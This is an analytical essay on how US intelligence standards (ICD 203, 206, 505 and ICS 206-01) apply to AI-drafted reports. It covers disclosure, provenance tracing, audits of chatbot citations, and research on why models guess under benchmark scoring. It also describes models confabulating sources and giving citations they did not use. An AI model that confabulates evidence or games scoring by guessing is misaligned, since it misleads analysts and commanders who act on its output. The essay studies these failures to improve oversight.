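Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in December 2004, after inquiries into the September 11 attacks and the intelligence failure on Iraq. The act created the post of Director of National Intelligence and required the director to assign someone to check that finished products were timely, objective, independent of political considerations, based on all available sources and consistent with good tradecraft. Reviewers had to ask whether analysts had properly described the quality of their sources, expressed their uncertainty, separated intelligence from their own assumptions and judgments, and considered alternatives where appropriate.

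The director's office, ODNI, issued Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203 in 2007 to put this into practice, and replaced it in 2015. The current version, *Analytic Standards* (2015), has nine tradecraft standards, the first four of which match the questions the act sets for reviewers. None mentions AI, but several apply directly to a model's draft.

Analysts should describe whatever affects a source's credibility, such as access, motive, expertise, possible deception and the age of the information. Most of these factors apply better to a human source, such as a freight clerk, than to a model, but information from either can be out of date.

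ODNI gives seven levels of likelihood, each with a percentage range. "Likely" means 55 to 80 per cent and "very likely" means 80 to 95. The Admiralty Code's lack of such numbers is one of its weaknesses. But a model can write "likely" because the word is common in similar reports, even if no one has estimated a probability. Analysts must explain the basis for the uncertainty in a major judgment, so an analyst who finds "likely" in a model's draft should either work out a probability or delete the word.

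Analysts must also separate intelligence from assumptions and judgments. For example, "fourteen crates arrived" is intelligence, "the clerk had no reason to lie" is an assumption, and "the plant is preparing to enrich uranium" is a judgment. A model can easily combine all three in one smooth sentence, and the analyst then has to separate them.

A companion ODNI directive, ICD 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to add a numbered endnote whenever they cite a source directly or a judgment depends on one. They also write a source descriptor, a short account of the source's strengths or weaknesses. ODNI strongly encourages a summary of the sources as a whole, including which ones meaningfully corroborate each other. A frank summary of that kind in 2002 would have shown how much depended on Curveball.

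The most useful rule for catching confabulations is that an endnote should refer to the most original source that has the information in a usable form. An analyst who followed this rule would find that the Hamburg supplier was confabulated, because no document names one.

### What the 2024 standard adds

ODNI signed a more detailed standard, ICS 206-01, on 2 December 2024. It covers publicly available information, commercially available information and open-source intelligence, and it replaced a 2017 version that was not public, according to Federal News Network. Pangea Research, which quotes the standard at length, says the 2017 version did not mention AI.

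Analysts must now cite an AI tool in enough detail for a reader to judge what it contributed and how far to trust it. Pangea Research explains that a generative AI tool's answer can change with the model version, the wording of the prompt and any standing instructions to the system. Zubic's checklist in *ICS 206–01* includes the tool's name and version, its relevant settings, the origin of its training data and measures of its performance.

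The standard's own example contains rather little information. Mason's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT* reproduces this sample descriptor, which consists of the name of an imaginary platform, TalkXYZ, and a prompt asking for a formal report on the history of Beijing with citations from National Geographic. A model given that prompt might well invent an article, and a reader could not tell from the descriptor whether anyone had checked that the articles existed.

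Reports that rely on computer vision programs, which identify objects in images, need different details. The analyst should disclose what images the developers trained the program on, how accurate it is, and the minimum score the analyst required to accept a match. Two common measures of accuracy are recall, the share of real cases that the program finds, and precision, the share of its flags that are correct.

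Precision can be very misleading. In the earlier example of a million ships, the model's recall was 95 per cent but its precision was only 1.9 per cent, because so few ships carried weapons parts. If testers had used a collection in which half the ships carried them, the same model's precision would have been:

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.005) = about 99.5 per cent

Both figures would be true. An endnote that gives the precision should therefore also give the share of real cases in the test.

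Commercial data raises a similar problem, since the company that sells it often did not collect it. Analysts should disclose the original owner or creator, where the data is stored and any changes the seller made. ODNI had already told agencies, in its *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024), to check such data for underlying biases and inferences. For example, a ship's position may be a tracking company's guess to fill a gap between two signals, and an analyst who knows this should tell the reader.

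If a source changes quickly and helped to shape the conclusions, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year after issuing the product. This matters for chatbots because their answers may not be repeatable. A year may be too short, since the agencies withdrew Curveball's reports about 19 months after the October 2002 estimate. Under ICD 206, agencies keep the sources for estimates and other products with a stated lifespan while the judgments remain valid, for up to five years, but many products have no stated lifespan.

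### A disclosure for an invented cargo report

Suppose an analyst reports that a ship, the *Halcyon Reach*, is carrying vacuum pumps suitable for enriching uranium. The analyst gave the ship's manifest to a chatbot, used a vision program to find the ship in a satellite image, and took its route from a commercial tracking service. Leaving out the classification markings, the disclosure might look like this:

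| Source | Endnote |
|---|---|
| Generative AI | CargoChat, version 4.2, used on 14 May 2026. Prompt: "List the goods on this manifest that have nuclear uses." Input: scan of the manifest. The developer has not published the origin of the training data. Testers found 6 errors in 400 sentences summarising shipping reports. Nobody has tested it on nuclear goods. |
| Computer vision | HullFinder, version 2, matched the ship in a commercial satellite image of 12 May with a score of 0.91. The analyst accepted scores above 0.80. In a test on 2,000 images, half of them showing the right ship, precision was 96 per cent and recall 88 per cent. |
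| Third-party data | Route from SeaTrack, which buys ships' position signals from other companies and estimates positions where signals are missing. The agency saved a copy on 14 May. |

The reader learns a lot about the tools but not whether vacuum pumps appear in the manifest. One more line would make that clear: "Manifest, page 3: 'pump assemblies, 14 crates'. The description 'suitable for enriching uranium' comes from the model."

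The rule about original sources should lead the analyst to write that line, but an analyst may wrongly treat the AI citation as a substitute for it. Pangea Research explains that an AI tool counts as a source under the 2024 standard, and compares the tool's training data to a human source's access. The comparison is misleading because the model had no access to the ship's hold. An analyst who cites CargoChat for the claim about uranium can complete the endnote without having any evidence for the claim.

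### Reports that can go out without one

Agencies nominate the types of product that ICD 206 covers, and ODNI keeps the list. Only products that analysts write to convey assessments are eligible, so the directive doesn't cover raw reports. Someone who writes up a model's conclusion as a raw report, as may have happened with the Chinese ship, could avoid the sourcing rules and make the conclusion look as if it came from a source.

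It is unclear whether the directive applied to the ship report. The analyst worked for a special operations command, which is part of the military and not one of the 18 organisations in the intelligence community. The Pentagon can hold its analysts to the same standards, but none of the press accounts mentions whether it did.

ODNI allows an agency to issue a covered product without its sources when full sourcing is not feasible, such as in a crisis or during a time-sensitive or unit-level military operation. The agency must then reissue the product with its sources within 30 days, by which time a boarding would be over. An agency can also ask for a permanent exemption for a whole type of product.

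An urgent warning to a patrol can reasonably go out without ordinary endnotes, because formatting them would delay it. It is much less reasonable to leave out a notice that a model produced the main claim. Software could add that notice in a second, and it is most useful to readers who have the least time to check anything else.

ICD 505, set out in ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), separately requires agencies to inform recipients, by a watermark for example, when AI has "produced or substantially influenced" the data they receive. Agencies can omit this notice for operational or security reasons or to protect sources and methods. The directive also exempts free public tools from most of its requirements, including the notice, if an agency has not modified them and uses them lawfully on the same terms as everyone else. An answer from a free public chatbot could therefore reach a reader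 without a label, although analysts would still have to cite it in any product that the sourcing rules cover.

ODNI does not define "substantially", so it is unclear whether help with drafting counts. An official quoted in GovCIO Media's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence* described the 2024 standard as a way to cite AI's answers, inferences, judgments and scores. That would include a chatbot's claim about a cargo but perhaps not a request to tidy the prose. The US Geological Survey (USGS) asks its scientists to disclose more, and gives them a sample disclosure even for help with grammar.

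The distinction between content and drafting is not always clear. Raw Story reports that the analyst in the ship case also used AI to format the finding as a standard report. If that is right, the formatting might count only as drafting help, even though it probably made the finding more convincing.

### Who checks, and what can a reader do?

Each agency must review its own products against ICD 203, and ODNI evaluates them too. ODNI also monitors how well agencies follow the sourcing rules. These reviews may reveal general problems, such as analysts often leaving out the model's version, but the analyst's supervisor is responsible for stopping a particular report and may see only a draft with endnotes that look in order.

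An analyst who thinks a colleague's report breaks the standards can complain within the agency and then to ODNI's analytic ombuds, who handles such concerns confidentially. People have to feel safe enough to use that route. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that firings and the removal of security clearances are teaching intelligence staff to keep quiet. If so, fewer errors will come to light under a written standard than before, however well it is worded.

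A model's name and prompt are less useful to a reader than they seem. Few commanders will have access to the same model or know how well it reads manifests, and running it again would be weak corroboration.

Disclosing the prompt is probably more useful than naming the model. "List the goods on this manifest that have nuclear uses" is a leading question, and Allen and Peterson's tests showed that hints can sway a model. A reader who notices the leading question can ask what a neutral one would produce, but not if the report shows only a finished sentence about uranium. Most readers will not study a prompt unless a decision already worries them, so the analyst should study it first.

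### US policy in 2026

Title 50 of the U.S. Code required the Director of National Intelligence to set policies on AI by late December 2024. Avril Haines, then the director, signed ICD 505 on 17 January 2025. Under the directive, staff are accountable for any analysis they base on AI and must be able to challenge and reject AI outputs. Agencies must register and audit their models and, as far as practicable, keep outputs traceable to inputs. Where relevant, they must also design AI systems so that analysts can comply with ICD 203 and 206.

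The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which the three senators criticised after the ship story, put more weight on speed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted the military to be able to use new commercial models within 30 days of their release, and argued that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than imperfect alignment. A month is not long to measure a new model's error rate on an intelligence task, so analysts would often have to disclose in an endnote that nobody had tested the version they used.

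ICD 505 took its minimum rules on risk from President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, which Trump replaced on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The duty to label AI's influence is in ICD 505 itself, so it did not automatically lapse. In July the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives* still listed ICD 505, along with the 2015 versions of ICD 203 and 206. But a notice on ODNI's *Policies* page says the policies are under review for compliance with "Executive direction", so outsiders cannot easily tell how firmly agencies apply them.

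Commentators disagree about how much the new memorandum changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive move from cautious governance to rapid adoption. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the civil liberties group EPIC accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

Two former officials read the memo more favourably in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks it requires both speed and safeguards, with testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards. Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon, sees more continuity than change, but questions whether anyone trusts this White House to carry out the parts about responsible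 use.

Both emphasise that the memorandum places accountability with commanders and agency leaders. This is sensible but not sufficient, and it makes labelling more important. A commander cannot fairly be held accountable for trusting a model's claim if nothing in the report showed that it came from a model.

CIA director John Ratcliffe defended a fairly bold approach to AI at an Amazon Web Services conference on 30 June. According to FedScoop, he called AI "a domain in which the CIA must excel" and promised to "take smart risks", experiment and "course correct as we go". He also insisted that people would make the decisions, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The article also cites a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon's revised targeting principles would let AI initiate action while people monitor it, whereas people currently take the first step.

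Ratcliffe's argument for taking smart risks has some force, because an agency that waited for a perfect model would learn very little about the imperfect ones its rivals were using. The argument also supports disclosure, because officers can correct course only after they notice an error, and they can learn which tool to stop using only if somebody recorded which one produced it.

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, is in charge of the intelligence standards, and since October 2026 he has also held the White House's AI portfolio (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). This could give the standards more influence in government, or it could leave Clayton less time to work on them.

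America's allies have faced the same questions with less public rule-making. In 2024 SCSP and ASPI found American and Australian agencies cautious about deploying generative AI, partly because they lacked clear legal and policy guidance. ICS 206-01 and ICD 505 have since filled some of that gap for the American agencies. In Britain, the CETaS study for the Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ recommended disclosure in layers. Ministers would get an assessment they could understand without technical knowledge, and those who asked could also get details of a system's performance and limits. This suits a busy minister better than an endnote full of settings, but only if the top layer mentions AI, because a minister who does not know AI was used will not know to ask for the details.

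### Rewrite the standards or enforce them?

McMahon (2024), in a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, suggested that it might be time to re-examine ICD 203 because of AI. A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief goes further, arguing that the standards should cover the data that goes into a model, the prompts and the reasons for choosing that model, and that agencies should build the standards into their AI tools. It says ICD 505 only partly closes the gap.

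The 2024 standard illustrates that gap, because it has the most detailed rules on citing a model but is about public and commercial information. An analyst whose model processes only intercepts has the general duties in ICD 203, 206 and 505, with no equally detailed public instructions on what to write in the endnote.

One argument against rewriting the standards is that the ship report, as CNN described it, would fail the existing ones. An analyst who had properly described the sources and separated evidence from judgment could not have presented a chatbot's reading of a manifest as an established fact. On this view, the agencies need better enforcement, because hurried people would ignore a new edition of ICD 203 too.

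More rules could make things worse. The Cipher Brief's article itself warns that tradecraft can turn into a bureaucratic performance, and likens the detail of the endnote rules to that of *The Chicago Manual of Style*. An analyst who has to fill in a model's version, settings and training data may have less time to read the manifest, and reading it is the check most likely to catch an invention.

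The second argument is stronger for ICD 203, whose principles apply unchanged to a model's draft. It is weaker for ICD 206, because enforcement cannot help with a report that the directive doesn't cover or one that has 30 days to add its sources. ODNI could address this fairly narrowly by requiring an AI notice on raw and urgent reports from the start, and by requiring every endnote that cites a model to identify the passage behind the claim or state that there is none. ICD 206 already allows ODNI to issue separate standards for new kinds of source, so ODNI could set the endnote rule for secret material without reopening ICD 203.

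## Can each claim be traced back to its evidence?

An endnote that points to a passage helps a reader only if the passage contains the claim. An analyst can check one sentence against its source in a minute or two, but a model can draft 200 cited sentences faster than anyone can read them. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose a strict test for machine-written research. An independent reviewer should be able to verify its claims with far less effort than it took to generate them, using only the report, its provenance record and the cited sources. Meeting that test literally is almost impossible when a model writes a page in seconds, but it is still a sensible aim, because nobody will check a report if checking means redoing the research.

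### Five steps from a draft to checked claims

A checker first splits the draft into single claims. Suppose a model writes, "A Hamburg company sent fourteen crates of vacuum pumps, which reached the plant on 9 March." The sentence makes separate claims about the supplier, the quantity, the contents, the destination and the date. The clerk's report covers the crates, the pumps and the plant, but not the company or the date. A checker who treats the sentence as one claim may find the crates in the report and approve the whole sentence. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to split chatbots' answers into statements and set aside those without content, such as "That's a great question!"

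Each claim then needs a source passage, meaning the exact words and their place in the document, which is much more useful than a link to a 40-page file. It is best to attach the passage while drafting, because anyone who does it later has to guess which words a citation was meant to cover. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had to build such a guess into their software, which applied a citation at the end of a block of text to all the uncited sentences before it. For the Hamburg company, the passage field stays empty.

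In the support check, a person or a second model reads the claim beside the passage and decides whether the passage supports it. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues made two grids, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. One grid marks the sources that the answer cites for each statement, and the other marks the sources that support it. Comparing the grids shows wrong citations and supporting sources that the answer listed but did not cite.

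Software should also record every transformation, including translations, summaries and edits, along with the tool's version, the time, the input and the output. In the earlier example of the invented date, this record would show that 9 March first appeared in the translation model's output.

Finally, the record has to be carried over into the next product. If a briefing for the minister copies a sentence from an assessment, the briefing's record should lead back through the assessment to the clerk's recording. An agency can also follow these links forwards from a withdrawn report to every product that used it, which the American agencies could not do for their Iraq reporting.

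### The record behind one sentence

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, has a general model for such records called PROV. It has three basic parts. An entity is a thing, such as a recording or a sentence. An activity uses or produces entities, and an agent is the person, organisation or program responsible. For the sentence "Fourteen crates of vacuum pumps reached the plant", the record might look like this:

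| Entity produced | Activity | Entity used | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording 17 | Interview, 14 March | None | Case officer |
| English transcript | Translation, 15 March | Recording 17 | Translation model, version 3 |
| Raw report, paragraph 2 | Writing, 15 March | English transcript | Case officer |
| Draft sentence | Summarising, 18 March | Raw report, paragraph 2 | Drafting model, version 4.2, run by analyst A |
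| Result: "supported" | Support check, 18 March | Draft sentence and raw report, paragraph 2 | Analyst B |

An analyst who doubts the number of crates can trace it back up the table to the recording. The table also shows that analyst B checked the sentence against the raw report, not the recording, so B could still have missed a translation error.

PROV describes how an output was produced, but Rasheed and colleagues point out that this is not enough to show why a claim is correct. A model can use a paragraph and still misread it. They propose adding links that state whether a source supports, contradicts or refines a claim, with a score from 0 to 1 for the strength of the support. A port log that lists twelve crates would get a "contradicts" link to a claim that gives a different number, and the next reader would see the conflict. Their example is constructed, so it is still unclear how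 much time the links would save a working analyst.

American agencies already have a format for part of this. ODNI's *Source Citations* describes how to write the citations in analytic products as structured data that software can search. The format is meant to make judgments easier to trace to collected information and to let collectors see how often analysts use their reports. The latest public version, revised in May 2022, predates the 2024 rules on citing AI tools. The format can help an agency find every product that cites a withdrawn report, if analysts entered the citations.

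### Citation recall and citation precision

Researchers commonly use two measures for cited text:

citation recall = statements fully supported by their citations / statements that need a citation

citation precision = citations that support their statement / all citations

Suppose a draft has ten statements that need evidence, and twelve citations. Eight statements have full support, so recall is 8/10, or 80 per cent. Nine citations support the statements they are attached to, so precision is 9/12, or 75 per cent. Of the other three, two are attached to the two unsupported statements, and the third is attached to a statement that has enough support without it.

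Both precision and recall are necessary because a model can do well on one and badly on the other. A draft with one valid citation and nine uncited statements has 100 per cent precision and 10 per cent recall. Neither measure accounts for importance, so an unsupported statement about the colour of a lorry counts as much as one about uranium.

### Real pages, missing facts

Earlier audits found serious problems with how chatbots cited sources. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to DW, a German broadcaster that took part, 31 per cent of the answers had serious sourcing problems. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine chatbot search and research tools in August 2025 and found that citation precision ranged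 from about 40 to 80 per cent. Developers have since replaced most of these models.

Invented links have become less of a problem where software searches before it cites. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) repeatedly sent 651 questions to a small OpenAI model, gpt-5.4-nano, with web search on. The model's searches had returned all 22,315 pages it cited.

A citation can lead to a real source that does not support the claim. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of models on open questions in biomedicine, almost every citation led to a real paper, but another model judged that 15.9 per cent of 4,649 such citations did not support the claim. That model read only titles and abstracts, so it may have missed support in the body of some papers, and the true figure could be lower.

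Onweller and colleagues at the accounting firm PwC tested 14 models on 130 research questions. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, more than 94 per cent of links worked and more than 80 per cent of cited pages were on the right topic. But the share of stated facts that the pages supported ranged from only 39 per cent for GPT-5 Mini to 77 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. The judge, again a model, failed a claim if the page contradicted it, did not contain it or left it uncertain. The rule for assigning citations to earlier sentences may have lowered the scores somewhat, since some citations may have applied only to the last sentence.

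The same researchers varied how many times two models could use their search tools:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, facts supported | Claude Opus 4.6, facts supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

The links still worked and the pages stayed on topic, so a reader who clicked on a few would have noticed nothing wrong. Onweller and colleagues think the models had trouble keeping facts from many pages apart. Longer searches may also have led to more ambitious claims that were harder to support. Either way, an analyst should not take a long list of sources as a sign of careful work. Both models are now out of date, and newer ones may decline less as searches get longer.

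Other tests have produced much better scores. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which citation accuracy was 78 per cent for OpenAI's research tool and 94 per cent for Claude with search. Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from that benchmark, so the gap probably comes more from differences in the models, the number of searches and the marking than from the questions. An intelligence service therefore can't rely on a percentage from any of these audits and has to test its own system on the kind of documents it uses.

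There is little published evidence. Palmieri and colleagues found only one confabulation rate for a complete open-source intelligence system. It was 4 per cent, measured under favourable conditions that others could not reproduce.

A model can also overstate what a genuine document contributes. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, gave three tools all 102 articles from a published review of a weather pattern called the Spanish plume. The tools correctly identified the 18 articles that discussed the pattern in substance. But they also put 40 to 79 per cent of the other 84 articles in that group, although these mentioned it only in passing. An intelligence analyst could make the same mistake by citing five reports as evidence about a plant's pumps when four only mention the plant's name.

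### Where unsupported statements enter

When a research system runs several model-driven programs in sequence, an audit of the finished text can't show which program introduced an error. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined three open-source systems of this kind. In each, a searcher collected extracts or summaries of web pages, a researcher turned them into notes, and an orchestrator assembled the final report. Hirsch and colleagues compared each program's output with its input, then traced errors in the final report back to the program that had made them.

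Across 20 questions, citation recall was 58.7 per cent for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5 for MS-Agent and 7.1 for TrajectoryKit, which used a much smaller model throughout. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator repeatedly attached an invented, precise statistic to a source that did not contain it. This is the same kind of error as the Hamburg supplier, but the citation makes it look genuine.

The programs made the fewest mistakes when they worked on one document at a time. In AI-Q, 3.8 per cent of the extracts from single pages had errors, compared with 70.8 per cent of the sampled sentences in the researcher's notes, which combined several pages. Yet the orchestrator introduced 84.7 per cent of the errors that reached the final report. About 30 per cent of its errors were statements that its input did not fully support, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations. An analyst could fix many of the citation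 errors by finding the right passage, but may have to delete an unsupported statement.

Two simple changes to AI-Q helped. The first gave the orchestrator the original extracts instead of the researcher's notes, and the second instructed it not to use information without citations. Each raised recall from about 65 to 70 per cent on 50 questions, and precision rose from 88 to 94 per cent with the extracts and to 91 with the instruction. The standard error of each recall figure was about four points, so the true gain in recall could be smaller. The first change is still a good rule for intelligence work, where the drafting model would receive the paragraph from the raw report instead of another model's summary.

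### How far to trust the support check

A model that checks whether sources support claims also makes mistakes. Hirsch and colleagues found that their method gave the same label as human judges for 76 per cent of 50 sentences. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between their judge model and human annotators on 100 checks, which they called moderate agreement. If the checking model is related to the one that wrote the draft, the two may also share errors.

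An imperfect check can still save a lot of reading. Suppose ten of a draft's 200 claims lack support. A check that catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 190 leaves the analyst about 19 claims to examine. About half of these are false alarms, and the check misses one unsupported claim. The analyst should therefore read the passages behind the most important claims, whether or not the software has flagged them.

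Developers can accept more false alarms to miss fewer errors, or the reverse, and a single score may not show which they chose. *CiteAnchor* (2026) describes a program that looks for invented or faulty references. It wrongly flagged 54 valid references and missed 89 bad ones, while an earlier program, CiteAudit, wrongly flagged 149 and missed 23. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of flags that are right with the share of bad references found, were almost identical at 0.841 and 0.838. Before a boarding, the program with more false alarms would be the better choice, because checking a valid reference takes a few minutes.

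Some systems judge a suspect report as a whole. In *An Educational and Validation Tool for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Janku, Xiao and Caris tested a program called VeraCTI on 150 reports about hacking threats. VeraCTI extracts key sentences from a report, searches for other articles about them, and looks up internet addresses and file fingerprints in security databases. A language model then uses the results to estimate how likely the report is to be false or misleading.

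| Type of report (50 of each) | Share correctly identified | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 88% | 0.90 |
| Written entirely by a model | 96% | 0.95 |
| Genuine, with details altered by hand | 78% | 0.79 |

VeraCTI put about 11 of the 50 altered reports in the wrong category. It had the most trouble with reports in which only a few technical details or conclusions had changed. Most of the facts in such a report are correct, and they outweigh the false one in an overall score. A made-up date in an otherwise accurate draft creates the same problem, which is a strong reason to check each claim separately.

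The program also rejected some genuine reports because they described new threats that few others had written about. The Admiralty Code's credibility scale has the same weakness.

### A correct citation that the model did not use

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also influenced what the model wrote. If a model asked for Germany's capital answers "Berlin" from its training alone and then cites a retrieved page that agrees, the citation is correct but unfaithful. In the paper's experiment, up to 57 per cent of citations were unfaithful, though this figure comes from a model that is now old.

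*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the experiment with small open models and better controls. A model answered questions from five passages and cited one for each sentence. The researchers then copied four words from its answer into a passage it had not cited and ran the model again. In one case, the model had said that Heath Ledger played the Joker in a Batman film and had cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, even though the Ledger article was still available.

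The citation moved in this way for 9 to 15 per cent of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3 per cent on a set based on other web pages. Three versions of the model trained with rewards for correct answers did no better. The experiment shows that matching words can change which source a model cites, but larger current models may behave differently.

For most readers a correct citation is enough. If the clerk's report says that fourteen crates arrived, the report supports the claim, however the model came to write the sentence. Faithfulness, or whether the model actually relied on the report, matters more when the agency withdraws the report. A model that never relied on it may repeat the claim in a new draft with another citation, so the analyst can't assume that the claim will disappear. Running the model again without the report is a useful test. If the claim still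 appears, the analyst should find out whether another document supports it or the model is supplying it from training.

### What tracing cannot recover

A model's weights, the internal numbers set in training, do not normally link back to the training texts. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model keeps what it learned only as these numbers. Some methods try to work backwards from an answer to the texts that influenced it, but *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes the results of these methods as inherently probabilistic. An analyst can search for a document that supports a claim drawn from the weights, and the record should then state that the analyst found the document after the model made the claim.

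This gap is easy to overlook in tools that search only some of the time. In *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, gpt-5.4-mini searched the web for 50.3 per cent of requests. Its answers to the rest averaged more than 1,300 characters but cited nothing.

A complete record also can't show that what a genuine document says is true. If the clerk invented the delivery, the claim in the minister's briefing can be traced perfectly back to the recording and still be false.

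When an officer pastes a sentence into an email or a slide, the hidden link to its source is usually lost. Software can search for the original sentence but may not find it if the officer has reworded it. A short visible reference, such as "report 4471, paragraph 2", is more likely to survive, though people can delete that too. If nobody kept the original, as may have happened with the police force's Copilot search, nobody can later rebuild the link with certainty.

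### What a signature proves

Agencies can protect a document with a cryptographic signature. Software first computes a fingerprint of the file, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one character. It then uses a private key, which only the signer should have, to create a signature from the fingerprint. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file.

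Checking the signature would expose a change from "fourteen crates" to "forty crates" after signing, but not a mistake the case officer made before signing or a thief's use of a stolen key. If Germany's intelligence service had signed every report from Curveball, all the signatures would have been valid even though the mobile factories he described did not exist. Similarly, a signature from a chatbot's operator would prove that the chatbot produced an answer, but not that the answer is true.

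Digital signatures are more useful against forgery. The person who forged the Niger papers could imitate a letterhead, but could not have produced a valid signature without the government's key. This helps only if the supposed author normally signs documents, because otherwise a missing signature is not evidence of forgery. A signature also covers a whole file, so it does not verify a sentence copied into another report.

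Developers can also build hidden marks into a model's text to identify the model that wrote it. Pang and colleagues consider such marks more certain than guessing a text's origin afterwards, as long as the marks survive. A mark can identify the model that wrote the Hamburg sentence, but not a document that supports it.

### When readers may not see the passage

Secrecy can prevent the person who most needs a good record from using it to check a claim. A commander may be cleared to read an assessment but not the transcript behind it, because the source's exact words could reveal who the source is. The commander can see the endnote but can't compare the claim with the passage it cites.

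Someone with access can do the comparison instead and pass on the result. The commander's version might read, "An analyst outside the drafting team compared this sentence with the original transcript on 18 March. The transcript gives the number of crates but not the supplier." The commander has to trust the checker, but learns much more than from a grade of B2. The agency could also give each source a code that stays the same across reports, so that readers can tell when three reports come from one person. However, a hostile service with several of those reports could use the code to work out who the source is.

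Access also affects what a model can find. Al Kalbani and colleagues had two AI agents search for the 102 articles on the Spanish plume with and without a university library login. Codex found 42 without the login and 82 with it, and Claude Code found 15 without it and 79 with it. Similarly, a drafting model on a network cleared only for less secret material may find nothing about a Hamburg supplier because the one relevant document is on another network. The record should therefore list the collections the model searched, so that an analyst with wider access can search the others before deleting the claim.

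## Can the model's own uncertainty reveal a confabulation?

An analyst can check a claim against its source only if a source exists and the analyst has clearance to read it. A warning from the model itself could help without access to a source. When a model invents a date, its output probabilities may reflect uncertainty that doesn't appear in the finished sentence. Researchers have tried to detect that uncertainty by asking the model how sure it is, asking it the same question several times, and reading its internal activations as it answers.

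### Why a model guesses when it could say "I don't know"

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as Kalai was born in the autumn.

The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, trace such guesses to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns from a huge collection of text. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can spell correctly in sentences it has never seen, but nobody can work out one person's birthday from other people's. Kalai and colleagues prove that producing true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones. Leaving out some small corrections:

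share of false statements generated ≥ 2 × share of statements misjudged as true or false

A related result links a model's error rate on arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, to the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the number of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much remained unseen. Much of what an intelligence service wants to know, such as who supplied a particular crate, probably appears in public text once at most.

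This limit applies to a model straight after the first stage of training. Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 points more on average than admitting ignorance. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Developers who tune their models for high scores are therefore likely to produce models that guess.

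The proposed remedy is to deduct points for errors and tell the model how many. If an error costs L points and the model has a probability p of being right, a guess is worthwhile only when:

p − (1 − p)L > 0, or p > L / (1 + L)

With a penalty of 3 points, guessing makes sense only above 75 per cent confidence. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version that *Nature* published in April 2026, tested a similar rule on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 short factual questions. The models declined more questions as the penalty rose. But at penalties equivalent to 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero and would have done better by never answering.

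*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) also attributes confabulation to human raters, who prefer answers that agree with them and so reward a model for agreeing. It cites a proof that no language model can be right about every possible question. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that confabulation is still avoidable because a model can abstain. That is true, but a model that abstained at the slightest doubt would be of little use to an analyst.

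Knowing when to abstain seems to be a separate skill from knowing the answer. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model with only four billion parameters learned to judge its own reliability about as well as much larger models. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes how to train models to answer or abstain at the confidence level the user requests. An earlier attempt produced models that behaved much the same whatever level was requested. If the new method works on the largest models, an analyst looking for leads could request 50 per cent confidence, and a commander about to act could request 90.

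### How often current models guess wrong

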